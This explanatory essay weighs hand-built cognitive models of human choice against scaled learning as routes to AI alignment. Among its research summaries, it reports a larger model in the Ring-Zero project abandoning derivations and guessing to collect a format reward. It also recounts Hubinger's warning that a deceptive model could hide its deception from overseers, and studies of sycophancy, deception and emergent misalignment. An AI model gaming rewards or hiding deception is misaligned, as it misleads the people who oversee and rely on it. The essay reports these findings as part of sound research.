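# Can hand-built cognitive models keep pace with scaled learning in AI alignment?

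## What a cognitive model is and what it would have to compete with

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of the difficulty comes from people, who act on mistaken beliefs, give vague instructions, change their minds halfway and pick things they later regret. A system built to serve them has to infer what they want from noisy and incomplete evidence. Some researchers, many of them cognitive scientists, propose to build cognitive models, which use equations or code to describe how people think, and have the AI system reason with them. Others would train large neural networks on records of what people did, said or preferred, and let the networks find the patterns. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI history supports this second approach. Whether cognitive models can keep pace depends partly on how good they are and partly on what they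 are used for.

A cognitive model is an explicit mathematical or computational account of how people form beliefs, make choices or speak. Its parts have stated psychological meanings.

### Coffee or tea

A person stands in a corridor with coffee to the left and tea to the right, then takes one step left. An observer wants to know how likely it is that coffee is the person's goal.

The model starts with how somebody who already has a goal would walk. Under either goal, a step towards the drink has a value of 1 and a step away has a value of 0. People do not always take the better step, so the model uses the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, people pick better options more often, and a parameter β (beta) sets how consistently they do so.

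P(left | goal) = exp(β × value of left) / [exp(β × value of left) + exp(β × value of right)]

With β = 2, a coffee-seeker steps left with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. A tea-seeker does so with probability 1 / (e² + 1), or 0.12. Bayes' rule then turns the question round, from how a goal produces steps to what a step reveals about the goal:

P(coffee | left) = P(left | coffee) × P(coffee) / [P(left | coffee) × P(coffee) + P(left | tea) × P(tea)]

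If the observer had no idea beforehand, P(coffee) and P(tea) are both 0.50, and the answer comes out at 0.88. For a second step left, the 0.88 takes the place of the 0.50 and the same sum gives 0.98. Other settings give other answers:

| Consistency β | Probability of coffee at the start | After one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
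| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

Every number here has a meaning that someone without statistical training could dispute. The starting probability is what the observer believed before the person moved, and a colleague who knows that this person drinks tea nine days in ten can say that it should be 0.10. The β of 0.5 describes someone who wanders, so two of their steps give little evidence about their goal.

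The higher the β an observer assumes, the more a person's mistake misleads the observer. Suppose the person does want coffee but absent-mindedly steps right. An observer who assumes β = 2 lowers the probability that they want coffee from 0.50 to 0.12, while one who assumes β = 0.5 lowers it only to 0.38. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β increases. In its simulations, overestimating how consistent people are did more harm than underestimating it.

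Cognitive scientists call this kind of reasoning inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have led a planner to act as the person did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applied it to mazes, where nobody has to assign values to steps by hand. Each straight step carries a penalty of 1 and each diagonal step √2 until the walker reaches the goal. A planning algorithm calculates the expected total penalty for each available move, and the softmax rule is applied to those totals. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move around walls towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared these ratings with the model's probabilities.

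Their simplest version gives the walker one fixed goal. Faced with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back, it can account for her only through a low β, which is to say that she is erratic. Another version adds a parameter γ (gamma), the chance that a walker switches goals after any step, and that version can conclude that she changed her mind. When volunteers judged the goal while the path unfolded, the goal-switching version fitted them best with β at 2.0 and γ at 0.25. When they looked back over a finished path, the best values were 0.5 and 0.65. Baker and colleagues could say what the shift meant: the volunteers now took the aliens to be noisier and readier to switch. They even had a suspect, a line in the new instructions telling volunteers that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. (These values of β rest on a different scale of costs and do not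 compare with those in the corridor.)

### Where the softmax rule comes from

The softmax rule appears in nearly every model that the two camps argue over. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, and traces its form to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on human choice. Its core assumption is that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The value differences, by contrast, add: the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If the odds depend only on the difference in value, they must therefore follow an increasing function that turns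 sums into products. Only the exponential does this, so the odds are the exponential of β times the value difference, which is the softmax rule with β as its one free number.

The rule fails when the same assumption does. If a person likes coffee and tea equally, the rule gives each a probability of one half. If a second, identical coffee counter opens beside the first, the rule gives each of the three options one third, so the probability of coffee rises to two thirds even though the person's tastes haven't changed. Pitis notes that the assumption fails for similar or correlated actions, and identical counters are the extreme case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that the rule is convenient, since raising β from zero to infinity moves smoothly from random to perfect choice, but argues for seeking alternatives. These include the random-utility models that market researchers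 use, in which people always choose the option they value most, but how much they value each option fluctuates.

### What a trained network has instead

A network trained on thousands of walks down the corridor would take in the person's positions and output a probability of coffee. It might well be more accurate than the model above, because it could pick up habits that no researcher thought of. But it would compute that probability using a great many numerical weights, none of which anyone has assigned to a goal, a prior belief or a degree of consistency. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which deep networks predict behaviour in complex tasks well but their black-box nature limits their use for building theories. Deep networks also tend to need far more data than cognitive models do. *Small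 Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game.

In alignment, the usual learned approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs from a language model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. They then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores well. Nobody writes down what makes an answer good, but the method still uses one piece of psychology, the softmax rule, to connect scores to choices. With two options, this rule is what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Ordinary practice keeps β fixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form is equivalent to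 setting it to 1, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Both camps therefore write in some psychology, but they differ over how much.

### Four jobs for a cognitive model

Arguments over cognitive models often go wrong because the two sides have different uses in mind. There are at least four.

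A cognitive model can infer what people want, as in the corridor example. It can also predict how they will choose or judge. A developer may need to know both, because a person who wants correct answers may still give high marks to a fluent wrong one. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review for engineers who build robots and control systems, makes a related distinction between forward models of how people decide and inverse models of how people interpret the decisions of others. In the corridor example, the softmax rule is the forward model, and Bayes' rule inverts it.

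A more ambitious use makes the cognitive model the AI system's own reasoning architecture. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that works this way. For example, a person in a puzzle full of locked doors might ask, "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red. CLIPS contains a probabilistic program, which is code that describes an uncertain process and can be used to infer hidden causes from observations. The program models a person who picks a goal, works out a joint plan for both parties, acts on it according to the softmax rule, and sometimes says part of it aloud. From the person's actions and words, CLIPS infers a probability for each goal. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across those goals, so it hands over the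 key that fits the person's likely plan.

The remaining use is auditing, which means using a cognitive model to describe or check another AI system. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), for example, studies language models in place of human subjects. The audited system can be arbitrarily large and opaque, since the cognitive model stays outside it.

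### How much the researcher writes in

"Hand-built structure" is anything about how people think that a researcher writes into a system instead of letting it learn from data. Systems vary in how much of it they have, and CLIPS is close to a complete hand-written program. It models people as choosing goals, then plans, then actions, then words. Only the last stage uses a learned system, a large language model that estimates how likely a person would be to phrase a given command in a given way.

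Baker and colleagues fixed the form of their model and fitted its parameters to data. Fitting can give β and γ any value, but no amount of data will add goal-switching to the version that lacks it. That version will always treat a woman who changes her goal in the street as erratic.

The lightest kind of cognitive model is a prior that data can override. In the bottom row of the table, the observer starts out nearly sure of tea but thinks coffee much likelier after two steps left, and a third step raises the probability of coffee to 0.98. A few observations can correct a mistaken prior like this, but a model with a mistaken form can miss the right answer however many observations come in. An objection to complete programs therefore doesn't automatically apply to priors, although some critics doubt both.

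Language models have recently been used to write cognitive models, so "hand-built" no longer describes all of them. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* describes CogFunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites small symbolic programs and the search keeps those that best fit people's recorded behaviour. The resulting programs are explicit, and psychologists can read them. If methods like this work, the labour of writing cognitive models becomes a weaker argument against having them.

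### What "competitive" means

A safe method does little good if developers decline to use it. Alignment researchers discuss this worry in terms of an "alignment tax", which markovial and Dakara, in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, describe as the extra developer time, computation and money that an aligned system requires compared with an unaligned alternative, plus any performance it loses. The tax can range from zero, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning the system destroys all its usefulness. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Christiano separates two responses, finding the will to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it.

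In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano observes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so he judges an alignment strategy by how much one has to give up. Ideally, an aligned system would need no additional domain-specific engineering, not much more data or computation, and no restriction on technique. He would count a strategy as a success if the share of resources going to alignment fell towards zero as systems grew more powerful. Otherwise, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk, unless governments or companies coordinate to prevent it. Cognitive models are at a disadvantage by this standard, because writing psychology into a system is almost by definition domain-specific engineering. Christiano expects even a hand-engineered informative prior over human values to stop working as the underlying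 learning improves, though he hopes that somebody will find a scalable way to infer values from behaviour.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided competitiveness into two kinds in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the work that people want advanced AI to do. The corridor model is training-competitive, since it needs no data and can run on a pocket calculator, but it is not performance-competitive, since it covers only two drinks. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* adds the date by which a method would be ready. It rates schemes for training AI systems to have human values as strong on performance and fairly good on cost, but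 weak on date because they are probably harder to get right.

A method is competitive in practice if its performance and cost are close enough to those of the best alternative that developers have no strong reason to abandon it. How close it must be varies. Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's safety team, makes the general point in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the impact of an alignment tax depends on its context.

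How good a cognitive model has to be depends mostly on what it is used for. The standard is highest when the model is a product's reasoning architecture, because the product can't do anything the model can't represent, and customers will compare it with products that don't have those limits. A model that infers what users want has to handle whatever they want, and it competes with a reward model that improves with every batch of ratings. When the task is to predict human choices, the comparison is easier to settle because researchers can score both approaches on the same choices.

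An auditor does not have to be as capable as the model it audits. It only has to measure something narrow, such as how a language model trades honesty against kindness, accurately enough to act on and with so little overhead that nobody skips it. Rebuilding the auditor by hand for every new model would bring back the overhead that Christiano worries about. Deception would remain a problem even if the overhead were low. Hubinger, discussing a scheme in which a human inspects a model with the help of its previous version, warns that a deceptive model might hide its deception even from an overseer stronger than itself. He thinks much would depend on the overseer's tools for looking inside the model. An auditor far weaker than its subject can still be useful on a system that is not hiding anything, but its failure to find a problem is poor evidence that nothing is hidden.

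## The case for leaving the structure to learning

Christiano expects a hand-engineered prior over human values to stop working as the underlying learning improves. AI researchers have seen this happen with other kinds of built-in knowledge, and in *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) called it the biggest lesson of their 70 years of work.

### Why built-in knowledge loses

Sutton's argument starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if they will always have the computers they have now. If computing power stayed fixed, building in what people know about a problem would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and only some methods can use it. Two methods seem to Sutton to keep improving however much computation they get: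 search, in which a program tries many possible moves or answers, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience.

He bases the lesson on four observations about the history of the field:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way of further progress.
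4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Most computer chess researchers had worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search and special hardware. Sutton recalls these researchers complaining that brute force was not a general strategy. They also complained that people didn't play chess that way, which was true but didn't affect the result.

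Speech recognition is a closer parallel to alignment, because the built-in knowledge was about people. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities statistically. The statistical methods won, even though the knowledge built into the other systems was accurate enough. Over the following decades statistics came to dominate language processing, and deep learning later did better still with less human knowledge and far more data.

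Sutton grants that a researcher could in principle pursue both approaches, but he thinks that in practice they compete for time, and people grow attached to whichever they have invested in. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

The essay's second point is that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex". Sutton tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about those contents, such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. The corridor model is a simple way to think about another agent, since it reduces a person to a goal, a prior and a β. Sutton would build in only the methods that let a system find such regularities for itself. On his view, an observer of the corridor should learn how people walk towards drinks the same way it learns everything else.

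### Who should build the model of the mind

Two years before Sutton's essay, a group at DeepMind made a related case with more attention to psychology. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) replied to Brenden Lake and colleagues, who wanted machines to have humanlike ingredients such as an understanding of physics and of other minds. The DeepMind group agreed that intelligence depends on rich internal models, and that prior knowledge helps most when it concerns pervasive features of the world, including the mental states of others. But they wanted artificial agents to learn these models with as little hand-engineering as possible.

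Botvinick and colleagues' main reason was that hand design needs a science to draw on. Physics has one, and so does theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. They doubted that anybody could write comparably detailed models of human dialogue, architecture, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. This partly favors cognitive scientists, since inferring a goal from a person's movements is among the tasks where hand design has the most support. The case for hand design is weaker for a general assistant, whose users might ask about cuisine or ice skating, and always in dialogue. Even CLIPS, the red-key assistant, relies on a language model for phrasing.

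The two groups also argued over what counts as a fair comparison. Lake and colleagues had written a program that assumed characters consist of pen strokes and learned handwritten characters from very few examples. DeepMind researchers had trained a network that could produce plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, and Lake and colleagues objected that the network needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the designer who built in the strokes had also relied on a great deal of prior experience, the designer's own "pretraining". They added that their network worked on human faces without any change, whereas a model made of strokes is tied to handwriting. The point about experience is fair, but when few people have recorded the behaviour being modelled, a researcher's own experience may be the only pretraining available.

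Botvinick and colleagues also questioned whether a model has to be true. Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for everyday purposes but too crude for particle physics, and they thought an agent's models should likewise suit its tasks. A learned model of people could then be psychologically inaccurate and still help a system serve them well. That inaccuracy is much easier to accept when the system only has to hand someone the right key than when somebody wants to read the model to find out what the system assumes about people.

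### From winning games to serving people

Sutton's essay does not discuss alignment, but those who extend its argument to the subject start with what language models have already learned. An older worry in AI safety was that human wishes have too many unstated conditions for anyone to write them all down. Roger Dearnaley proposed a "Bitter Lesson" approach to alignment in July 2024 and recounts its history in *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*. He considers the older worry largely out of date, because a model trained on an enormous record of what people ask for, praise, regret and condemn learns human values in more detail than any researcher could put into a formula. The remaining difficulty is motivation, since the same record is full of selfish and deceitful people, and the model also learns to imitate them.

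Dearnaley's remedy is more data of a particular kind. The simplest version would train a model only on text in which everybody cares about the well-being of all humanity. He rejects it because a model trained without examples of realistic people would misunderstand the first one it encountered. He therefore adds what he considers the minimum complexity. The training text portrays people as they are, but every AI in it behaves well, and markers show whether an AI or a person is speaking. When the trained model generates text, the surrounding software starts it off as an AI and stops it if it switches to speaking as a human. Almost no psychology goes into this design, since the model learns from examples how people behave and how a good AI responds to them. Dearnaley guessed that generating a suitable dataset for a human-level system would cost about $40 billion, compared with about $100 billion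 for the training run. That is a heavy alignment tax, even if developers would have to generate some of the data anyway.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a controlled test of something similar, without the markers. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) on text containing varying amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened but persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

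It has not held up everywhere. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the favourable documents, another on 230,000 of the unfavourable ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On conversations from more realistic settings, the favourable and unfavourable documents had mostly similar effects, and on tests of the models as agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories of bad AI behaved better than the one trained on stories of good AI. OpenAI called these early negative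 results and suggested that the documents might have been too few or come too late in training.

Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the paper by Tice and colleagues, has noted another limit of their method, which did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This occurs when later training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It is fairly safe to say that language models know a great deal about human values, but there is much weaker evidence that more text of the right kind will reliably make them act on that knowledge.

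### Scaling the researchers too

A more recent version of the scaling argument concerns alignment researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models, if they now help to build their successors, could help alignment researchers in the same way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reported a large trial carried out under an Anthropic fellowship programme.

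The experiment covered ten alignment failures, among them deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and saw the scores before trying again. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

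The trial also gave 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the humans could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. On deception, the automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but Anthropic describes the best automated method as 20% better than the best human one.

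Another experiment by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on Sutton's point. It compared 30 new runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so the human guidance seems to have added nothing. But the agents in both sets had read the same literature, which human researchers wrote. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Of all the methods the agents proposed for reducing sycophancy, 98% followed one published technique.

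The fixes for all ten failures also lowered scores on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The study's check on general ability didn't flag these drops because its samples were too small to rule out drops much below 11 to 13 points. The procedure also needs a benchmark to measure improvement, so it can't fix a failure that nobody has yet measured.

The study supports the case for scaling by showing that agents are cheaper than human researchers, at roughly $4 an hour compared with $150. It does not compare a trained fix with a cognitive model. Cognitive scientists could use the same agents, since an agent that can write training methods can presumably also write cognitive models, as the language model in CogFunSearch already does.

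### A reward that one model needed and a larger one did not

Most evidence for the bitter lesson comes from comparing different systems years apart. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare two pretrained language models within one project, one with 104 billion parameters and the other with 1 trillion. They trained both by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without human-written solutions. The smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to structure its reasoning clearly and check its own work. The larger model did both without that reward. It also learned faster, reaching 89% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200.

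A single case like this can refute a general claim. Anyone who argues that a hand-written component is indispensable because a system fails without it must now say how large that system was. The case can't show that all such components become redundant, and the same project kept several. Tang and colleagues still rewarded the larger model for putting its answer in a required format, and in the first stage of training they also penalised it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. When they tested these two components on the smaller model, a looser format rule led to endless garbled text after the answer, and removing the penalty made training collapse. They lacked the computing power to run such tests on the larger model, so nobody knows whether it could have been trained without these components.

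Scale also produced unwanted behavior. When the larger model neared what it treated as its length limit, it sometimes abandoned a derivation and guessed, because a guess in the right format could still earn a reward. Tang and colleagues add that this kind of training works within a "rigid upper bound" set by what a model learned in pretraining, which for a language model comes largely from human writing.

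### What the winners had won at

In each of Sutton's cases, people could check the system against an answer that did not depend on it. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a listener can tell whether a transcript has the right words. Nobody scored the systems on legibility, or on faithfulness to human wishes beyond the wish for a program to win or transcribe correctly.

The rules of chess define winning, but for an assistant, working out what counts as success is a large part of the problem. A reward model's score only estimates what people want. More computation will raise the score, but whether it also gives people more of what they want depends on how well the score tracks their wishes. Sutton's cases are therefore good evidence that scaled learning will get better at whatever developers can measure, but weaker evidence about what to measure.

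Proponents of scaling can reasonably reply that measurement can improve too. Developers can collect more ratings, build more varied benchmarks and test whether a gain on one carries over to another. Chen and colleagues found that the result generalised when they tuned a method on several benchmarks, but not when they tuned it on only one. On legibility, Tang and colleagues report that their larger model wrote clearer reasoning than four strong rival models across 90 competition problems. However, the judge was another language model, and a clear account of how to reach an answer may not describe the computation that produced it.

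### The structure that stayed

A week after Sutton published his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems contained plenty of human design. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard way to recognise objects in images. People designed it to apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately to recognise a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Brooks argued that people also choose the network's architecture, assemble its training data and write the labels, so scaling moves human ingenuity elsewhere without removing it. Dearnaley's proposal contains little psychology, but it too depends on human judgement, because somebody has to decide how the well-behaved AI should behave in roughly a quadrillion words of text.

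Even Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on hand-built features as well as search. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that it evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One concerned rooks placed behind pawns that could capture other pawns, and it was critical in the second game of the match. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. "Ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and a developer has to choose a method now.

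Defenders of scaling can accept most of this. Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use. Botvinick and colleagues were willing to build in assumptions that were highly generic and left the detail to learning, such as convolution. On this reading, the disagreement is over how specific the built-in structure may be. The softmax rule with a fixed β looks fairly generic, unlike a complete program such as CLIPS.

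How exact the knowledge is may matter as much as how specific it is. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende, who co-wrote the DeepMind commentary, as saying that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Rezende was explaining why machine learning in particle physics and protein folding had done so well by building in symmetries. A symmetry of physics holds without exception, so building it in rules out only wrong answers. The softmax rule is easy to write down, but it mispredicts choices when a second, identical coffee counter opens. By Rezende's test, most of psychology is closer to chess heuristics than to physics, which favours the scaling side.

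Brooks would also weigh all of a solution's drawbacks, including its electricity use and the concentration of research in a few rich companies. He warned in 2019 that chips were improving more slowly and that ever larger training runs were not sustainable. Nielsen, however, expected computation to become perhaps a million times cheaper over the next few decades. Developers have kept scaling, and Tang and colleagues used 320 high-end graphics processors for their experiments alone.

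### Whose knowledge a language model contains

The most awkward doubt about extending the bitter lesson to alignment comes from Sutton himself. In a September 2025 podcast interview, quoted in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026), he called it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of his bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". A language model has to get its facts and its feel for language from people, whereas AlphaZero could generate unlimited games and learn from who won.

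Rogers distinguishes a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. She argues that no method can avoid human knowledge when that knowledge is a large part of what it is modelling. In her view, synthetic text can teach a model what a summary looks like, but people must keep supplying the facts in the summary.

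A defender of scaling can reply that what matters is how knowledge enters the model. People wrote novels, complaints and legal judgments for their own reasons, and the network learned whatever regularities they contained, without anyone building in a theory of mind. This is still learning in Sutton's sense, and it doesn't require any researcher to be right about how people think. Because people wrote for their own reasons, the written record is also richer than anything a team of cognitive scientists could have produced on purpose.

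This reply weakens the alignment argument, though. If language models are partly a way of building in human knowledge, then by Sutton's reasoning their successors should depend on it less and learn more from trial and error, as AlphaZero did. Those successors might be more capable, but they would draw less on the record of human judgement that makes language models look promising for alignment. Someone would then have to supply an account of what people want by other means.

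## The case for building in human-like structure

Cognitive scientists have worked on parts of such an account for decades, largely by studying how children come to understand objects and other people. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues drew on that work to propose what a machine would need in order to learn as people do. Botvinick and colleagues were responding to this article.

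The article contrasts two ways of learning. In pattern recognition, a system finds features that predict something, such as the label on a picture or the points in a game. In model building, it works out what caused what it observed, so it can explain those observations, imagine how things might have gone differently, and plan. Lake and colleagues see model building as the core of human thought and the main reason people learn so much from so little.

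### From objects to other minds

Two of their ingredients, which they call "start-up software", appear in infancy. The first is intuitive physics. Two-month-old babies already expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. The second is intuitive psychology. Babies expect people to have goals and pursue them efficiently, and at around three months they begin to tell characters who hinder others from neutral ones.

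The other ingredients concern learning. Children build causal models, which represent what makes things happen. They also build new ideas from parts they already have, which the article calls compositionality. A letter from a foreign alphabet, for example, is a new arrangement of familiar pen strokes. And they learn to learn, so experience with one alphabet makes the next one easier.

A simple example shows why Lake and colleagues wanted more than pattern recognition for understanding people. A walks towards a box, and B steps in the way. Most observers would say that B is hindering A, and a system could reach the same answer with the simple cue that anyone who blocks another's path is unfriendly. But if the box contains something harmful, B is protecting A if A doesn't know about the harm, and being paternalistic if A knows and wants the box anyway. The cue would need a new exception for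 each case. An observer using inverse planning, the method from the corridor example, only has to change what A is assumed to believe or want to reinterpret B's action. An AI assistant about to take the box away would need to know which case applies.

Lake and colleagues leave open whether these ingredients must be written in by hand. They are agnostic about whether infants are born with them or learn them, and they allow that future networks might acquire them from experience, though they doubted that a network trained only to predict would do so. Their position is therefore compatible with much of the bitter lesson. Sutton's history shows that systems with hand-written knowledge tend to lose, but not whether the systems that beat them end up learning similar knowledge. The case for writing the knowledge in by hand rests on the further premise that learning will not supply it, or will supply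 it too late or too inefficiently.

### Growing up and scaling up

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026), an MIT cognitive scientist and co-author of the 2016 article, comes close to defending that premise. He contrasts "growing up" with "scaling up" as routes to intelligent machines. Growing up starts, as he thinks brains do, with machinery for modelling the world, estimating the results of each action and choosing the action with the best expected result. Language comes later and makes this machinery far more flexible. He points out that mice learn to handle objects and move around without language or massive training data, using brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Scaling up starts with a simple mechanism for learning patterns, in the hope that world models, reasoning and morality will emerge. Tenenbaum considers this a bet worth pursuing, "at least if you have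 a trillion dollars", but he is not surprised that it produces uneven abilities.

His examples of unevenness come from school mathematics. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on the AIME, a hard national contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. These models are old, and these failures may be gone, but the examples suggest that a year of progress on hard problems did not automatically fix failures on easy ones.

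But unevenness alone doesn't show what a system is missing, since cognitive models are even more uneven and most can do only one thing. Tenenbaum has better evidence from tasks on which researchers have compared both approaches with people. In a January 2025 study he describes, language models trained on both images and text could name the colours of stacked blocks but struggled to match people's judgements about whether the stack would fall. Years earlier, Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick had built a Bayesian model that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments with an approximate physics engine, like those in video games. It predicted people's judgements closely without any training on stability.

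The same model could also answer a new question, whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off a table if someone bumped it, just by simulating the bump. Lake and colleagues report that PhysNet, a 2016 network that relied on pattern learning instead, matched people at judging photographs of real towers and beat them on synthetic images. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer a single question about towers of two to four cubes.

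Tenenbaum and his collaborators then added language by having a language model translate verbal descriptions of a table, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", into code for the simulator. The averaged results of a few translations and a few simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as the image-based version had. The language model only had to translate the description, so a small one was enough.

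But physics is the easy case for hand design, as Botvinick and colleagues had argued, because the science is already finished. Tenenbaum admits that in every domain where his field has highly predictive models of reasoning, human scientists wrote the code for the world model "at least partly". Nobody programs a child this way, so he regards this as a major challenge for the theory as well as for engineering. His group proposes having a language model write a small probabilistic program for each new situation. He also expects that within two years, coding tools will cut the time needed to program a Bayesian model from weeks to a day or less.

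Like CogFunSearch, this would reduce the labour of writing cognitive models, but adopting it means conceding a good deal to proponents of scaled learning. When a language model is used to select the relevant variables in a canoe race or a family quarrel, the knowledge comes from scaled learning. The researcher still builds in the format: explicit variables, probabilities, and rules for combining them. This format is close to the generic structure that Botvinick and colleagues were willing to accept.

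### What alignment would gain

The alignment case for human-like structure depends on how well an AI that represents people's beliefs, goals and limits could serve them. The arguments so far don't address this, since a machine could learn as quickly as a child without acting on what people want.

Suppose a new user undoes a change that an assistant made to a document. The user may have disliked the change, not known why the assistant made it, or clicked the wrong button. A system that represents goals, beliefs and slips separately can weigh these explanations against the user's other actions and learn something from this one event, whereas a system that records only approval and disapproval would need many more events to tell them apart. Mark Ho and Thomas Griffiths describe this general approach in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. People's own inverse models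 matter too, because the user is also trying to infer the assistant's intentions.

Such a system could then show its reasons. Suppose the user deleted two long paragraphs and the system concluded that they prefer short ones. The user could reply that the two were duplicates, and the correction would apply to one identifiable assumption, as with the prior for tea in the corridor.

The system's errors should also be easier to anticipate, because people have long practice in guarding against each other's misunderstandings. They repeat important instructions and mention things a newcomer could not know. A system without human-like structure might excel at school mathematics but be unable to play tic-tac-toe, and almost nobody would think to check for that.

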